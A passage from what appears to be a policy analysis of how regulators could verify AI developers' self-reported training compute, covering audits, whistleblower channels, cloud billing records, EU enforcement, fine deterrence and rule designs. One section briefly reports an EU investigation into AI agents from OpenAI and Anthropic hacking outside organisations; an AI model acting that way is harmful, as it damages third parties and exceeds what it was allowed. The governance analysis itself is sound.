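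Because plants were randomly assigned to the new system, this is strong evidence that the four changes worked as a package. The experiment cannot separate their effects, but Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with higher pay and no checks could keep the extra money and still take a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. An auditor whose fee does not cover the measurements has a reason to make them up.

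The new system had gaps too. Auditors' reports still clustered slightly below the limit. Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their filters on those days. Roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit each year, under either system.

### From factories to AI models

An audit of training compute depends on the logs the company kept, because an auditor cannot measure a finished training run again without repeating it. For capability tests, an independent tester can rerun a sample on the same model with the same harness. This is closer to the Gujarat case, where technicians could measure a chimney again ten days later.

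A random audit is a weaker threat to a developer than it was to an auditor in Gujarat, because a developer files fewer reports. If technicians repeat 20% of readings, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them repeated. At the same rate, a developer that files one compute count for one model has only a 20% chance of being checked. The authority would have to check a much larger share of reports to pose the same threat.

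The EU has partly addressed the problem of who chooses the auditor. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission appoints the independent experts who evaluate models on its behalf. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether they have worked for the Commission before, which could make them too eager to please it.

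These conditions may be hard to meet in such a small field. Irregular, for example, has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission must take such ties into account but does not have to reject an expert because of them, so the difficulty will depend largely on how strictly it weighs them.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know things that meters don't record. For example, if a company relabels rejected synthetic data as a failed experiment to lower its compute count, its electricity bill stays the same, but the employee who changed the label knows the reason for the change.

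Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's anonymous reporting channel. Anyone with a professional connection to a model provider can write to a secure inbox in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving a name. But if only five people at a company know the full compute count, their employer may easily guess which of them reported it. Employees may also not realise that something is wrong, because a favourable reading of the guidelines may look to them like ordinary accounting. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a count is right.

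People outside the company have fewer options. The AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of providers of general-purpose models. Businesses that build products on someone else's model can complain about breaches of those duties, but they must sign the form. They may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on, and will rarely know how much computation the supplier used.

### Records held by suppliers

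To bill customers who rent chips, a cloud company has to record how many chips they used, of what type and for how long. These are three of the four numbers in the hardware formula for training compute. Ansari rates these records as usable now.

But each cloud company sees only the work done on its own machines, and a developer that trains in its own data centre generates no such bill. The records also do not show what a computation was for. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity, and it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Cloud companies may also be reluctant to report a large customer, much as the auditors in Gujarat were reluctant to fail a plant that paid them.

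A developer could also spread one training run over several accounts or cloud companies. This would make a false report harder to notice, although the count under the AI Act would still include all the training. Banks have a similar problem with customers who split a large payment to stay under a reporting limit.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could detect most splitting of training runs if they identified their customers, kept technical records, most of which they already collect, and shared information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator. Whoever received this information could then add up jobs that seem to belong together. Seferis and Fist would accept some false alarms, because they think an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed training run.

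Their conclusion assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies will be able to host such training, and that developers will want a finished model within about 18 months. It also depends on information-sharing that exists only in part and would require cooperation between governments that often disagree. They reasoned through possible cases instead of testing their method on real training runs, and they acknowledge that new ways of training across distant sites could defeat it. The idea is promising, but an authority could not rely on it today.

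Chips that count their own operations would extend checks to developers with their own data centres. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even a perfect meter would give only the total number of operations, so the developer would still have to say which of them count under the law.

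### EU enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of receiving them. According to Mondaq, it sent two sets of information requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data, as the Act requires, nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the first requests went out on 24 August.

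Anyone can see that a company has not published a summary, but outsiders cannot tell a company that failed to send a required compute notification from one whose model is below the threshold. The requests to the 30 companies therefore show that the AI Office is willing to act, but not that it could find a false compute count.

If a provider's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can then demand changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. For an evaluation, the European Commission can require access to the model's source code, its *weights* (the values of its parameters) and the machines it runs on. The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, the provider could learn the tests from the logs and prepare the model for them.

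With access to the weights, the Commission could count a model's parameters, which are P in the shortcut 6 × P × D. It could not get D, the number of training tokens, from the weights, so it would still need the company's training records. It may need them years later, as it has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, not counting time spent in court.

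The first serious test of these powers concerns safety incidents rather than compute counts. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked outside organisations, Euronews reported in October (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

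*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. The Commission is thus relying on another self-reported count, although here a victim may have noticed the break-in and could contradict the company. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), which also cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. At that point the Commission had not penalised either company.

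In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several research and advocacy groups call on the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves, including their compute use and test results. The groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on these declarations.

### What the maximum fine would deter

A model provider that breaks the AI Act risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Whether this deters a false compute count depends on the size of the company. Take two invented companies and assume that:

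- the safety duties would cost each of them €10 million
- the Commission detects 20% of false reports
- hiding the truth costs nothing
- the Commission always imposes the maximum fine and makes the company carry out the duties after all.

| | Turnover of €2 billion | Turnover of €100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €60 million | €15 million |
| Expected fine (20% of the maximum) | €12 million | €3 million |
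| Expected saving (80% of the duty's cost) | €8 million | €8 million |
| Cheaper on average | Honest report | False report |
| Detection rate at which lying stops paying | 14% | 40% |

The larger company does better to report honestly, because lying would save it €8 million but carries an expected fine of €12 million. The smaller one would save the same amount and faces an expected fine of only €3 million. The €15 million maximum applies to every company with a turnover below €500 million. At a 20% chance of detection, such a company gains by lying whenever the duties would cost it more than €3.75 million.

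A company this small could well train a model above the threshold. In the earlier example, a run just above 10^25 FLOP used 4,000 H100 chips for 60 days. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, that run would cost about $11.5 million.

The calculation leaves out several deterrents to lying. A company may have to keep false records and persuade employees to stay quiet. If the Commission finds out, the company may also lose customers, face lawsuits or have to withdraw the model. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine. Detection would have to cost the smaller company another €25 million before the expected cost of lying equalled the saving.

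Other omitted factors lower the expected penalty. The size of the fine depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so the Commission may impose much less than the maximum. The Commission may also take years to impose the fine, and a small company may be unable to pay it. The 20% detection rate is an assumption, since nobody knows what share of false compute counts the Commission would detect.

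Fines in the US states are much lower. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a duty cost $10 million and a company risked a single fine of $1 million, lying would pay unless the state detected at least 91% of false reports. A court might raise the total by counting several violations. But for any company large enough to be subject to SB 53's heaviest duties, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

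### Comparing ways to write the rule

Lawmakers can also change the rule so that a false count is less useful or easier to notice. Every design creates some new opportunity for gaming:

| Design | What it fixes | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Graded duties | One large jump in cost at a single threshold | Small understatements at every step |
| Separate cost and compute triggers | Replacing computation with spending, or the reverse | Charging costs to another project |
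| Company-level triggers | Dividing work among several models | Moving a model into a separate company |
| Itemised accounts | Omissions hidden in a single total | Labelling ordinary training as safety work |
| Anti-splitting rules | Dividing a service or training run into parts | Informal cooperation that no definition covers |
| Adverse presumptions | Benefiting from missing data | Hiding the total to which the presumption applies |
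| Keeping the count apart from its consequence | Aiming for a known threshold | Guessing or leaking how the authority decides |

#### Graded duties

Suppose the €10 million duty rose in ten steps of €1 million each as a model's compute grew. If the smaller company in the example understated its compute by one step, it would save €0.8 million on average and risk €3 million, so the lie would not be worthwhile. Understating by all ten steps would still save €8 million for the same risk. Grading the duty therefore removes the reason for small lies, but deterring large ones also requires fines that grow with the lie or a higher chance of detection, which large lies usually carry.

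In Spain, the government could have applied the higher weight only to residents above the first 5,000. At the threshold, one more resident would then have brought a town about 113 euros instead of 85,000. Town halls would have had no special reason to reach 5,000, but they would still have earned money from each ghost resident. The misreporting would also have been harder to detect, because towns would not have clustered just above the threshold.

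#### Cost, compute and the company

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the duties. Replacing human-written data with AI-generated data saves money but takes a lot of computation, so a developer that does this to get below the cost threshold moves closer to the compute threshold. The reverse swap moves it closer to the cost threshold. Having two figures also helps when one is unknown. For example, a company that buys synthetic data may not know how much computation went into it, but it has an invoice showing what it paid.

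A trigger based on the whole company avoids arguments about whether similar models count as one model or several. Casper and colleagues mention it as an option for developers with several nearly identical models. California's revenue test includes affiliates, so a developer cannot escape it just by moving a model to a subsidiary. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up with rich investors and no sales could train a very capable model.

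#### Itemised accounts

Casper and colleagues propose that a developer list each activity, such as preparing data, training or testing, show how it calculated the compute, and explain why it left anything out. The developer would then have to declare a doubtful omission that a single total would hide, or lie about a particular item, which an auditor can check against the logs. The proposal would exempt training that serves only to reduce risks. A developer could falsely claim this exemption for ordinary training, so it would have to justify each claim in a form that auditors can examine.

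These accounts would take work to prepare, and they could reveal trade secrets if the regulator's computers were hacked. Developers would also have to start filing them well below the threshold for the safety duties, because an omission in the developer's favour matters most near that threshold. If accounts were due from 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a developer that had used 10^25 would have to hide 70% of its compute to avoid filing.

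#### Splitting and missing data

To prevent splitting, Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They generally don't count the compute used to make free public resources, but suggest counting it if the developer released those resources shortly before, for example within six months. This would largely close the gap in the EU guidelines that lets a company lower its count by publishing its own synthetic data. A company could still publish the data and wait seven months, and two companies could cooperate without a formal partnership. A general ban on circumvention, like Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act, can cover such arrangements, but it makes it harder for honest companies to tell in advance what the law allows.

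The presumption that the General Court accepted against Zalando could also work for compute. If a developer had no logs of how fully it used its chips, the Commission could assume a high figure, such as 60% of peak speed. The run with 4,000 chips would then count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while a developer with logs showing 40% could prove that it had used only 8.2 × 10^24. As with Zalando, the rule would give developers a reason to keep good records, but it would work only if the Commission had a total to start from, here the number of chips and their running time. Cloud records could supply both for rented chips, but for a developer's own chips the Commission would need other evidence, such as purchase records.

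#### Keeping the count apart from its consequence

The household surveys in Colombia gave honest scores because nobody's benefits depended on them. Regulators could similarly collect compute figures from all large developers and base the duties on other evidence, such as capability tests. Developers would then have less reason to understate their compute, but more reason to lower their test results.

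The separation lasts only as long as reporters believe in it. If French inspectors began using payroll declarations to decide which firms owe a works council, some firms might start to falsify those too. This would be harder than falsifying the tax form, because the declarations determine employees' pensions, and an employee left out would have a reason to complain.

An authority can also keep its formula secret, as Colombia did after 2003. This works poorly for safety duties, because developers need to know the threshold before training starts so they can prepare. But a regulator can publish the threshold and still keep secret which records it will compare and which tests it will run.
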